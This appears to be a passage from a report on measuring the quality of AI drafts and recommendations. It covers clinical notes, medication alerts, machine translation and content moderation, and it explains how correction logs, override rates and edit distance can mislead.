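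The corrections then stopped reaching the supplier because a technical fault locked the secretaries out of the tool they used to check and forward the labels. The system deleted labeled data after a few weeks. The University of Copenhagen reports that one department's corrections failed to reach the supplier for a year without anyone noticing. Vase's paper describes the fault but not how long it lasted. It also reports a separate period of more than a year when, without Peter's knowledge, a glitch made his official recognition rate inaccessible.

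The problem could easily last a year. The doctors had never been able to see what their corrections achieved, so nothing changed on their screens when the corrections stopped working. The secretaries had more urgent work. The doctors had no official role reviewing the software's output, and the hospital gave them no extra time for it. To report a fault, they phoned the local IT department and tried to describe a problem they didn't understand. Vase calls the result *faux data work*, meaning effort that looks productive but improves nothing because of an unresolved technical problem.

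She recommends giving doctors clear figures on recognition and on the progress of their labeling, along with a better way to report faults, such as sending screenshots. But the existing recognition rate would reward doctors for correcting less. A monthly count of the corrections the supplier received would have been more useful, because it would have dropped to zero as soon as the fault began.

Giving a reason for each correction would also have to be very quick. The three doctors averaged 60 corrections a shift. Explaining them at half a minute each would have taken 30 minutes, nearly as much time as the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study lost to preventable failures. Clicking once for each correction, at two seconds a click, would have taken two minutes.

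### Corrected text as the answer key

Developers often score AI systems by comparing their output with a *reference*, a text treated as the right answer. Signed notes and published translations can appeal as references because a qualified person has approved them and they cost nothing extra. When such a text began as an AI draft, though, the editor usually changed only what seemed wrong. The reference therefore keeps the rest of the draft's wording, including any errors the editor missed, and the system that wrote the draft scores higher because its output is compared partly with its own wording.

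Suppose scribe A records 100 doses at a hospital and gets 10 wrong. Doctors correct seven of the errors, miss three and introduce none of their own. The hospital then scores scribe A against the signed notes. Scribe A matches the notes on the 90 correct doses and the three missed errors, so it scores 93 percent, although its accuracy is 90 percent.

Now the hospital runs scribe B on the same recordings. It gets 94 doses right, including the three that the doctors missed. The signed notes are wrong on those three, so the hospital marks scribe B down for them as well as for its own six errors, and its score is 91 percent. The hospital keeps scribe A, which makes ten errors for every six that scribe B makes. (If the two scribes had made some of the same mistakes, scribe B would have lost fewer points.)

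When a system is scored against its own corrected drafts and correctors add no errors, the earlier formula gives an apparent error rate of e × k instead of e. In the example, that is 10 percent times 70 percent, or 7 percent. If the doctors became busier and caught only 40 percent of the errors, the apparent error rate would fall to 4 percent, so less careful review would make the scribe look better. If they caught nothing, scribe A would score 100 percent, just as a doctor in Denmark who corrected nothing had a perfect recognition rate.

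Unlike a dose, which has one right answer, a sentence can be right in many ways, and this adds a second distortion. Suppose scribe A writes "Patient reports intermittent headaches for two weeks" and the doctor changes "two" to "three". Scribe A's draft matches six of the seven words in the corrected sentence. Scribe B writes "Three weeks of on-and-off headaches", which has the right duration but shares only three words with the corrected sentence. A score based on shared words will rank scribe A's draft higher, even though its duration is wrong.

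*Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) shows that even a perfect grammar correction system would score below 100 percent, because some of its valid corrections would match none of the references. A system whose own draft became the reference largely avoids this penalty, while its competitors receive it in full. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) notes that reference writers are often told to stay as close to the original text as possible. It also describes an experiment in which automatic scores came closer to human judgments when people were asked to paraphrase the references as freely as they could.

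The problem gets worse when an organization replaces its system but keeps the old references. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this at Amazon, where translators had edited the output of older translation systems. The edited texts stayed close to the vocabulary and sentence patterns of those systems, and were usually worse overall than the newer model's output. If the new model chose a better, more conversational Hindi word than the edited text contained, a word-matching score would fall, so the Amazon team decided not to use such scores for its main evaluation.

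Unedited drafts can be misleading too. In a pilot of Autonotar, an AI tool that drafts notes for Danish family doctors, doctors spent much less time reviewing the notes logged as unchanged than the edited ones. MedCom's *Evaluering af Autonotar pilotafproevning* (2025) found that in many cases doctors had not used the unchanged notes directly, which suggested that the notes weren't good enough. Treating every unedited draft as correct would therefore have counted some poor drafts as good.

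Making a reference without looking at the draft, as the researchers did with their own transcripts in the dictation study, avoids these problems but takes far more work than reusing signed notes.

### Corrections as training data

Corrections can still be useful to a developer. They show where a system went wrong on real work, and qualified people have already made them. How much a developer can learn from them depends on what the organization kept and how the developer uses it.

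The Amazon team tested several ways to train a newer model on the old edited translations. For English to Hindi, it used about 24,000 examples, each with the old system's draft and the translator's edited version. Another AI model ran seven quality checks on each text segment, covering qualities including accuracy, style and fluency. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven.

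Training the model to imitate the edited versions, which requires only the final text, raised that share by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model to favor the better of two texts, in this case the edited version over the draft. It made no clear difference, so keeping the drafts was not enough by itself.

Their own method, StalePO, raised the share by 14.9 points. It teaches the model that the edit was better than the old draft without teaching it to copy either. The training tends to make both texts less likely, the draft more so, while discouraging the model from moving away from its own original answer and limiting how far its choice of each successive word can drift. Professional translators who assessed 2,000 segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points. The method improved style and fluency, but accuracy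 fell slightly, by 3.5 points in the translators' assessment.

Nobody had recorded why the translators made their edits, so Dhaipule and colleagues used another AI model to pick out the edits that modernized the style or tidied the punctuation. They had no correctly labeled examples, so they could not measure how often the model chose correctly. For English to Turkish, they trained on 10,000 unfiltered examples and gained 4.6 points. The smaller gain might reflect the lack of filtering, but the language and the amount of data also differed.

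Recording the reason for each edit at the time would remove much of this guesswork. In the Keppra case, a useful record would contain both versions of the dose and a label such as "wrong dose". The vendor could then treat the dose change as an error to learn from, and either ignore the edit from "right arm" to "R arm" or keep it as one doctor's preference. The hospital could count how many doses its doctors had corrected that month.

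That count would still be lower than the number of wrong doses in the drafts. In the example of the 100 doses, a complete log would list seven errors, while the three the doctors missed would appear as text a doctor had read and approved. A vendor that trained scribe A on those notes would teach it to repeat those three mistakes.

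## Override rates

The override rate is the share of a system's proposals that people reject. A hospital may have a log of these rejections even if it can't reconstruct what its doctors changed. The rate is easy to collect because the software usually records the click. But a high rate can mean that the system gives bad advice or that people ignore good advice, and the log looks the same in both cases.

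### Choosing the total

Suppose a program recommends follow-up for 1,000 patients. It displays 500 of these recommendations to doctors and files the rest in the record. The doctors open 250 and reject 50. The override rate is 5 percent of all recommendations, 10 percent of those the program displayed and 20 percent of those the doctors reviewed. The last figure is the best guide to what doctors thought of the advice they read, but a hospital can calculate it only if its software records which recommendations doctors opened.

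MedGuard is a machine-learning system that adds diagnostic recommendations to medication alerts. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, it raised alerts on 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55 percent of the alerts. They did not accept about 43 percent of alerts, or about 1 percent of all prescriptions. Neither figure covers dangerous prescriptions that MedGuard failed to flag.

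### Wrong outputs and right outputs

Whatever the total, the rate combines two kinds of decision. Let e again be the share of outputs that are wrong, w the share of wrong outputs that people override, and c the share of correct outputs that they override. Then

override rate = e × w + (1 − e) × c

Two systems that each make 1,000 recommendations can have the same rate for very different reasons.

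| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong ones that people override | 100 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 800 | 950 |
| Right ones that people override | 0 | 50 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations left standing | 100 | 0 |

The first system is wrong four times as often as the second, and its users let half of the errors through. Users of the second system catch every error but also overturn 50 correct recommendations. If they replace all 50 with wrong decisions, 5 percent of the final decisions will be wrong, compared with at least 10 percent for the first system.

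An auditor who checked only the overrides would rank the two groups in the opposite order, because every override of the first system was justified, compared with half the overrides of the second. To find the 100 errors the first group let through, the auditor would also have to check the recommendations that people accepted.

### Checking whether doctors were right to override

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades because prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians read patients' charts and used published guidelines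 to judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent.

The override rate was a poor guide to that share, as these results from the review show.

| Type of alert | Setting and period | Override rate | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | Intensive care, June–November 2016 | about 87% | 0% |
| Drug interaction | Intensive care, July 2016–April 2017 | 91.9% | 82.0% |
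| Dose | Intensive care, July 2016–April 2017 | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Dose | Intensive care, September 2016–April 2017 | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Kidney function | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Kidney function | Intensive care, July 2016–April 2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |

The studies used different alerts and different criteria, and Poly and colleagues list no criteria for the study with the 0 percent result. But a hospital that knew only that its doctors overrode about 90 percent of interaction alerts could not tell whether the doctors or the alerts were at fault. The distinction matters for patients because, of the 23 studies, the five that looked at harm from drugs all found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

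*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney-related alerts over three years. Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged 85 appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was fluctuating around the limit for the drug. They found no good reason for the other 204. A few people heavily influenced the hospital's overall rate. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent of them, while the rest averaged 70 percent.

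*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports one of the few studies that also checked alerts doctors had not overridden. Reviewers examined 200 overridden alerts and 182 others, and found only 28 of the 382 (7 percent) clinically relevant. At least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were therefore irrelevant, and a review of overrides alone would have missed them. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the 7 percent does not describe the whole alert system. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), a study from Saudi Arabia, likewise assesses separately whether the system should have displayed an alert and whether the doctor should have overridden it.

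Machine-learning systems have produced fewer alerts, and doctors seem to accept more of them. MedGuard's acceptance rate implies an override rate slightly below the lowest in the older studies. But its trial had no comparison group, and acceptance did not always mean that the prescription was wrong. Doctors sometimes accepted an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, without changing the prescription.

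*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study of MedAware, another machine-learning system, at two Boston medical centers. Reviewers compared a random sample of its alerts with patients' charts and found that 92 percent were accurate according to the recorded data and 79.7 percent were clinically valid. On a hospital ward elsewhere, doctors accepted 43 percent of MedAware's alerts. If four in five of that ward's alerts were also valid, doctors there failed to act on at least 37 valid alerts in every 100 issued. The two settings may differ too much for this comparison, and a hospital would need both figures for the same alerts to check this estimate.

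### When overriding costs more than accepting

Doctors can usually dismiss a medication alert with a click or two, while accepting it may mean finding another drug. With other tools, accepting the output is much easier than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an argument published in the BMJ, describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

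If the doctor goes along with the tool, the patient may receive unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's care has been delayed and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

A doctor who notices what looks like an error may still accept the output because overriding it takes too much time or effort. That would be a reasonable choice rather than automation bias, but it would still count as agreement in the override rate, and a hospital might take a low rate as evidence that the tool is accurate. If drug alerts were easier to override than a thyroid tool's warnings, the same doctor could override nine in ten of the alerts and almost none of the warnings, even if the two systems were equally reliable.

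Toro-Tobon and colleagues object more broadly that regulators' reliance on clinicians to approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Requiring doctors to explain their overrides can discourage careless ones and creates a record of why the doctor disagreed, which silent corrections lack. But the reasons doctors give are often uninformative. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, "will monitor" was among the most common, and some doctors chose "other" and typed nothing. The requirement is also one-sided if doctors have to explain only their disagreements. A hospital could ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the doctor accepted the output, so that agreeing would not always be quicker.

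### Reversals in content moderation

The moderator who left up the war photograph overrode a classifier before it could remove the post. A platform that counts such decisions can estimate how often its classifier wrongly proposes a removal, but only for posts that reach a moderator. On some platforms, most removals happen without a moderator's review. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review. A person could reverse those removals only afterward.

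Many of these later reversals follow an appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The share of all removals that were wrong may be different, because users choose which decisions to appeal, and many people whose posts are wrongly removed may not bother. Platforms also judge these appeals themselves, so an error in a platform's rules or training could survive the appeal.

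Users can also appeal platform decisions to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where its staff could review the content, they overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59 percent. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't provide the content, so the center ruled for the user by default. Counting those rulings as reversals would raise the rate to 88 percent, although nobody had found an error in the platform's judgment.

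Among the cases it reviewed, the center overturned 52 percent of decisions to remove content and 63 percent of decisions to leave up content that someone had reported. The second group reveals posts that the platform should have removed, which ordinary appeals from users who lost a post can't show. In reviewed disputes over reported hate speech that the platform had left up, the center disagreed with the platform 70 percent of the time.

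The choice of denominator can matter even in very small datasets. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 appeals by people who had reported content. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid, generally because they weren't challenging an earlier decision. The approval rate is under 1 percent of all appeals but 11 percent of the valid ones.

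The DSA also requires platforms to publish accuracy figures for automated moderation, which are not override rates. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the share of correct predictions is misleading when one kind of case is rare. The law left open which dataset platforms should use and who decides the right answer. The first reports in a new standard format, which cover the second half of 2025, add *precision*, the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and *recall*, the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged.

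*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects figures from eight platforms. Facebook reported accuracy of 100 percent, precision of 96 percent and recall of 52 percent. All three figures can be true when few posts break the rules. In a set of a million posts with 1,000 violations, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would correctly flag 520 posts, wrongly flag about 22 and miss 480. Its accuracy would be about 99.95 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a system that flagged nothing.

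YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9 percent and recall of 0.15 percent for user content. Recall that low may reflect an unusual definition rather than how much YouTube misses. Definitions also make it risky to compare reports over time. In August 2025, TikTok (2025) reported accuracy of 99.2 percent for the first half of that year. Its figure for the next six months, in the new format, was 91.8 percent. These two numbers alone don't show that its moderation became worse.

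Each published figure can expose some errors and miss others.

| Measure | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal by a moderator before action | Wrong proposals to remove a post | Automatic removals and violations the system never flagged |
| Reversal after the poster appeals | Wrong removals that users challenged | Wrong removals without an appeal and violations left up |
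| Reversal after a reporter appeals | Reported violations left up | Violations that nobody reported or pursued |
| Precision | Wrong flags among those the platform checked | Violations the system never flagged |
| Recall | Missed violations in the platform's test data | Errors in the platform's own answer key |

These measures are difficult to connect. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found that earlier DSA reports gave moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate numbers, with no way to relate one to another. Even in the new reports, it is often unclear whether a person or a program made the original decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. If an appeal overturns one of those decisions, an outsider can't tell whether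 it corrected software or a moderator.

### Clicks without judgment

When most alerts are irrelevant, people may start dismissing alerts without considering them, which researchers call *alert fatigue*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors overlook alerts that could prevent harm. In South Korea's large hospitals, doctors override 73 percent of alerts from the national prescription-checking system, and *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* attributes this largely to fatigue. Fatigue moves w and c in the formula closer together. If doctors dismiss 90 percent of both correct and incorrect alerts, the override rate will be 90 percent however accurate the alerts are.

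Automation bias pulls the rate down instead. If people accept everything, the rate is zero for a perfect system and for a broken one.

Rules that require human approval can add many acceptances that involve little judgment. A doctor who has to approve 40 outputs before going home may approve them all from a list without opening any. The log will show 40 acceptances, just as it would if the doctor had studied each one. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarizes a viewpoint article which argues that human oversight of medical AI often becomes superficial because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. Requiring approval does not guarantee any of the four things reviewers need for effective oversight, which a commentary described by Duke Health's *Comment* lists as knowledge of the system, time, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

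Observation and interviews can sometimes reveal what a log leaves out. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital, during ward rounds and at other times, and then interviewed them about how they used the alerts. The prescribers overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts, a figure that a log could also have supplied.

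Some decisions don't fit the two categories. The endocrinologist might book another scan in six months instead of doing a biopsy or dismissing the warning. A doctor told to cut a dose from 500 to 250 mg might choose 375. Another might cancel a flagged order, which counts as acceptance, and enter the same drug again an hour later. Each hospital has to decide how to count these cases, so two hospitals whose doctors make the same decisions could report different override rates.

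People who stop using a tool disappear from its override rate. Suppose ten doctors receive 100 recommendations each. Two skeptics reject 40 each and the other eight reject 5 each, for an overall rate of 12 percent. If the skeptics switch the tool off, the rate falls to 5 percent. A manager could easily report this as growing trust in the tool, although the two doctors with the strongest objections have stopped using it. Reporting the number of active users next to the rate would show that some had left.

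### When a change is informative

A change in the override rate can warn that a system is getting worse, even though the rate can be hard to interpret on its own. If people keep overriding the same share of wrong outputs (w) and the same share of right ones (c), the rate changes only when the share of outputs that are wrong (e) changes. For example, if people override 80 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones, the override rate rises from 12.5 to 20 percent when e doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The larger the gap between w and c, the more the rate changes for a given change in e. If fatigue makes w and c equal, the rate stays the same even when the system gets much worse.

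The mix of cases often changes too. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 percent from 2020 to 2024. But the rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology. Doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had been prescribed such a drug before, and about 4 percent for everyone else. If the first group had grown from 60 to 80 percent of alerts, the overall rate would have risen from 37 to 49 percent without any change in the alerts or in how doctors responded to them for either group.

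A sudden rise in the override rate is most informative when it follows a software update and the types of cases, users, screen, and counting rules have stayed the same. Even then, the rise may come from a fault in the alert's timing rather than its recommendation. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also fired by accident when outpatient staff opened a patient's record. The alert's override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were.

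Related figures can help narrow down the cause. When Meta's enforcement actions rose sharply, DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* looked for signs that the company was blocking more innocent posts. The number of appeals had stayed level, but the article also checked how many succeeded, because a steady number could hide a growing share of justified appeals.

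A fall in the override rate is harder to interpret than a rise, because the system may have improved, users may have stopped checking its output, or skeptical users may have left. Checking a small sample of accepted and overridden outputs from before and after the fall would help distinguish these explanations.

If the team with 1,000 drafts a month had clicked to reject each draft it found faulty, its override rate would have risen from 9 percent in March to 19 percent in April. If it had instead accepted every draft and then edited the faulty ones, as the doctor did with the Keppra dose, the rate would have been zero in both months.

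## Edit distance on accepted text

An override rate misses edits like the Keppra correction, but software that keeps both the draft and the final text can count them. This count, called the edit distance, is easy to collect and includes fixes that nobody reported. Its main weakness is that it measures how much text people changed, and a large change may matter much less than a small one.

### Counting edits

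The best-known version is the *Levenshtein distance*, which NIST, the US standards agency, traces to a 1965 paper by Vladimir Levenshtein on error-correcting codes. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "Keppra one pump BID" into "Keppra 500 mg BID" takes these steps:

1. Replace the three letters of "one" with "500" (three substitutions).
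2. Delete "p" and "u" from "pump", which leaves "mp" (two deletions).
3. Replace the remaining "p" with "g" to make "mg" (one substitution).

No shorter route exists, so the distance is 6. A program finds the shortest route by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two texts and extending the answer one symbol at a time. Let L(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of the draft and the first j symbols of the final text. If i or j is zero, the distance is simply the length of the other text. Otherwise,

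L(i, j) = the smallest of L(i − 1, j) + 1, L(i, j − 1) + 1 and L(i − 1, j − 1) + c

Here c is 0 if the two latest symbols match and 1 if they don't. The three options correspond to deleting a symbol, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

The formula works equally well when each symbol is a whole word. For the Keppra line, it gives this grid, with the draft down the side and the final text across the top.

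| | (nothing) | Keppra | 500 | mg | BID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Keppra | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| pump | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| BID | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each cell gives the distance between the words up to that point. For example, turning "Keppra one" into "Keppra 500" takes one edit. The bottom right cell gives the distance for the whole line, which is 2.

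To compare texts of different lengths, people usually divide the edit distance by the length of the final text. The doctor changed 2 of 4 words, or 50 percent, but 6 of 17 characters, or 35 percent. Two hospitals with identical notes could therefore publish different figures if one counts words and the other characters.

### Translation edit rate

Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so a translator who moves two words to the end of a sentence appears to have deleted them and typed them again. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define a measure for machine translation that adds a *shift*. A shift moves a run of words and counts as one edit, however long the run is and however far it moves. The *translation edit rate*, or TER, is

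TER = edits needed to match the closest reference translation / average number of words in the references

In one of their examples, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The machine's version is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". One shift moves "this week", two substitutions turn "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia", and one insertion adds "American". That makes four edits for the 13 words in the reference, or 31 percent. Without shifts, the same correction would take six edits.

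The machine's sentence is fluent and lacks only the word "American", so 31 percent greatly overstates what is wrong with it. *Human-targeted* TER, or HTER, reduces this problem by comparing the machine's output with a corrected version of itself. A person edits the output until it is fluent and means the same as the reference. Then

HTER = edits between the output and its corrected version / average number of words in the references

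An organization that has only the draft and the corrected text can divide the number of edits by the length of the corrected text instead. Snover and colleagues avoided this because an annotator could then lower the score by writing a longer correction.

They tested both measures on 100 sentences that two systems had translated from Arabic into English. Even with four reference translations to choose from, TER averaged 49.6 percent, while HTER averaged 33.5 percent, so about a third of the apparent errors came from the choice of reference. HTER also separated the two systems, at 39.7 percent for the weaker and 27.2 percent for the stronger. Its correlation with the average human rating was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with only 0.48 between two sets of human ratings.

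This is good evidence that edit distance can measure draft quality, but the editing was unusual. Snover and colleagues had coached the annotators to make as few changes as possible, and the annotators took three to seven minutes per sentence. The researchers warn that without that coaching, annotators would take the easiest route, such as copying in an existing translation, and the scores would be much higher.

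Other annotators then checked the corrected versions and changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small mistakes that the first annotators had overlooked. These extra corrections raised the average HTER, so an editor who misses errors makes the draft look better than it is.

Editors at work have no reason to keep their changes to a minimum, and some change much more than others. In the French study of translated abstracts, the group of researchers changed DeepL's drafts, which were the best, more than the translation group changed eTranslation's, which were the worst. An agency that gave DeepL's drafts to the researchers and eTranslation's to the translation group could have concluded that eTranslation needed less correction.

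### One dose and sixty words of style

Suppose a doctor corrects a dose in a 200-word AI-drafted note from 50 to 5 mg, changing one word, or 0.5 percent of the note. A colleague rewords 60 words of an accurate 200-word draft to suit her own style, changing 30 percent. By edit distance, the colleague's draft was 60 times worse, although only the draft with the wrong dose could have harmed a patient.

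When people make many edits for style, these can also hide a decline in the drafts. For a batch of drafts,

share changed = (errors fixed × words per fix + words changed for other reasons) / total words

Suppose the team that checks 1,000 drafts a month receives drafts of 200 words each and changes an average of 18 words per draft for reasons unrelated to errors. If each error fix changes one more word, the team changes 18,090 of 200,000 words in March and 18,190 in April. The share of words changed rises from 9.05 to 9.10 percent, although the number of errors in the drafts has doubled. Even if each fix changed 12 words, the share would rise only from 9.5 to 10.1 percent. A new editor with different style preferences could easily change the share by more.

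The number of errors fixed also depends on how many the team catches. If the team had been careless in April and fixed only 90 of the 200 errors, its edit distance would have been the same as in March, but it would have delivered 110 errors instead of 10.

### Edits to clinical notes

The survey in which physicians rated AI-drafted notes for errors was part of a pilot at UC Davis that also collected edit figures. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives the scribe vendor's formula:

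share retained = 1 − (words inserted, deleted or substituted / words in the final note)

The hospital converted this into the share of each note that physicians changed. The median was 9.0 percent, and physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9 percent) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply figures for only those 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes, nearly all from family practice and internal medicine.

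The formula divides by the length of the final note, so it weights cuts more heavily than additions. A doctor who cuts a 200-word draft to 100 words makes 100 deletions, which counts as a 100 percent change. Expanding a 100-word draft to 200 words takes 100 insertions, which counts as a 50 percent change. A scribe that writes too much will therefore score worse than one that leaves things out, although omissions were the most common error in the pilot, affecting 18 percent of the rated drafts.

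Of the 356 drafts that physicians rated, 19 (5.3 percent) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. A doctor could remove either mistake by deleting a few words, which would barely affect a median edit distance of 9 percent.

The results for two specialties show the opposite problem, heavy editing of drafts that their users rated as good.

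| | Family practice | Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with edit figures | 571 | 21 |
| Median share of words changed | 8.3% | 34.4% |
| Drafts rated for errors | 182 | 26 |
| Median quality score (maximum 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest quality score | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The ear, nose and throat doctors gave the maximum score to every draft they rated, yet the median share of words changed was four times as high in their specialty as in family practice. A hospital that looked only at edit distance would probably have concluded that the scribe worked poorly for them.

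The comparison is suggestive at best, because only three otolaryngologists took part, they rated drafts of their own notes, and one with strong preferences could account for much of the gap. The score also penalizes errors lightly. It deducts only 0.2 points for each point of severity, on a scale of 0 to 5, so a draft with a single error of the highest severity still scores 3 out of 4.

A specialist might rewrite an accurate draft because it lacks much of what they need to record. In notes at UC Irvine, Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often added details specific to their field. In one hand surgery note, for example, the clinician replaced a general description with measurements for individual fingers.

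In the full counts from Irvine, changes to clinical content outnumbered changes of style. Guo and colleagues grouped 1,804 word-level changes into 713 edit units of one or more neighboring sentences and labeled what had changed in each unit. A unit could have several labels.

| What the edit changed | Edit units (of 713) |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 285 |
| Symptoms | 216 |
| Medication | 195 |
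| Diagnosis | 185 |
| Everyday words versus medical terms | 51 |
| Abbreviations | 32 |
| Degree of certainty | 29 |
| Empathy or politeness | 22 |

These counts are evidence that edit distance measures more than doctors' taste in wording. But a change to clinical content doesn't always correct an error. For instance, one edit changed "Cramping" to "Cramping at night", which may only add detail. The labels also had no category for shortening or rearranging text, although clinicians often did both, so deleting a repeated mention of a blood test would count as a change to a test.

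The eight people who labeled the edits agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.57 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they left a draft unchanged.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcripts, drafts and final notes from 248 emergency visits in Melbourne, Australia, and counted additions and deletions separately. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, a ratio of about eight to one. The median draft had 168 words. Doctors typically added 50 words to a draft and deleted none.

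Of the 872 passages that doctors added, 722 (83 percent) contained information that the software had transcribed but left out of the draft. Some of these details may not have mattered, since a useful note doesn't include everything said during a visit. But the pattern suggests the drafts were too brief, which a single total of about 20,400 changed words would not have shown.

The published totals imply that the final notes should contain about 60,500 words (the drafts plus added words, minus deleted ones), but Akhlaghi and colleagues report 54,140. At least one author is also affiliated with the scribe's vendor, but neither this nor the word-count discrepancy is likely to reverse a ratio of eight to one.

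The text a doctor adds to the draft can reveal only omissions the doctor noticed. If a patient mentioned an allergy and both the scribe and the doctor left it out, the draft and the final note would match on that point.

### Drafts that drop out of the comparison

Edit distance measures changes only to drafts that someone chose to work from, which can be a small minority of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford who could click "start with draft" or write their own reply. A draft was available for 9,621 replies, and the average clinician used 20 percent of the available drafts.

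*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates between 12 and 20 percent in several live trials. In one of these trials, clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. In examples from another, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. Edit distance would count the pleasantries as text the system got right.

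*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that edit distance was a common measure in research on AI-drafted replies to patients. It can be misleading when clinicians use few of the drafts. Suppose a system writes 1,000 replies, and clinicians start from 200 of them and change 20 percent of the words. After the vendor releases a worse version, clinicians start from only the 100 best drafts and change 10 percent of the words. The average edit distance has halved, although the system has become less useful.

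Reporting both the edit distance and the share of drafts used would reveal this change. But a low share doesn't prove that the drafts were wrong. The AI replies in these studies were generally longer than clinicians' own, and a doctor who wants to send two lines may find it easier to write them from scratch.

People can also discard part of a draft. At Irvine, the scribes wrote notes in sections, and clinicians chose which to insert into the record. Comparing the inserted sections with the final note doesn't account for the sections clinicians left out.

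Some tools let people ask for another draft instead of fixing the one they have. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes a program for animating sketches in which users could accept, repair or regenerate each AI proposal. The eight people who tried it repaired local problems and regenerated proposals that did not match what they wanted. The study was tiny and concerned animation, but if writers behave similarly, they will discard the worst drafts before editing begins. A writer who rejects three versions and accepts the fourth unchanged has an edit distance of zero if the software compares the final text only with the fourth.

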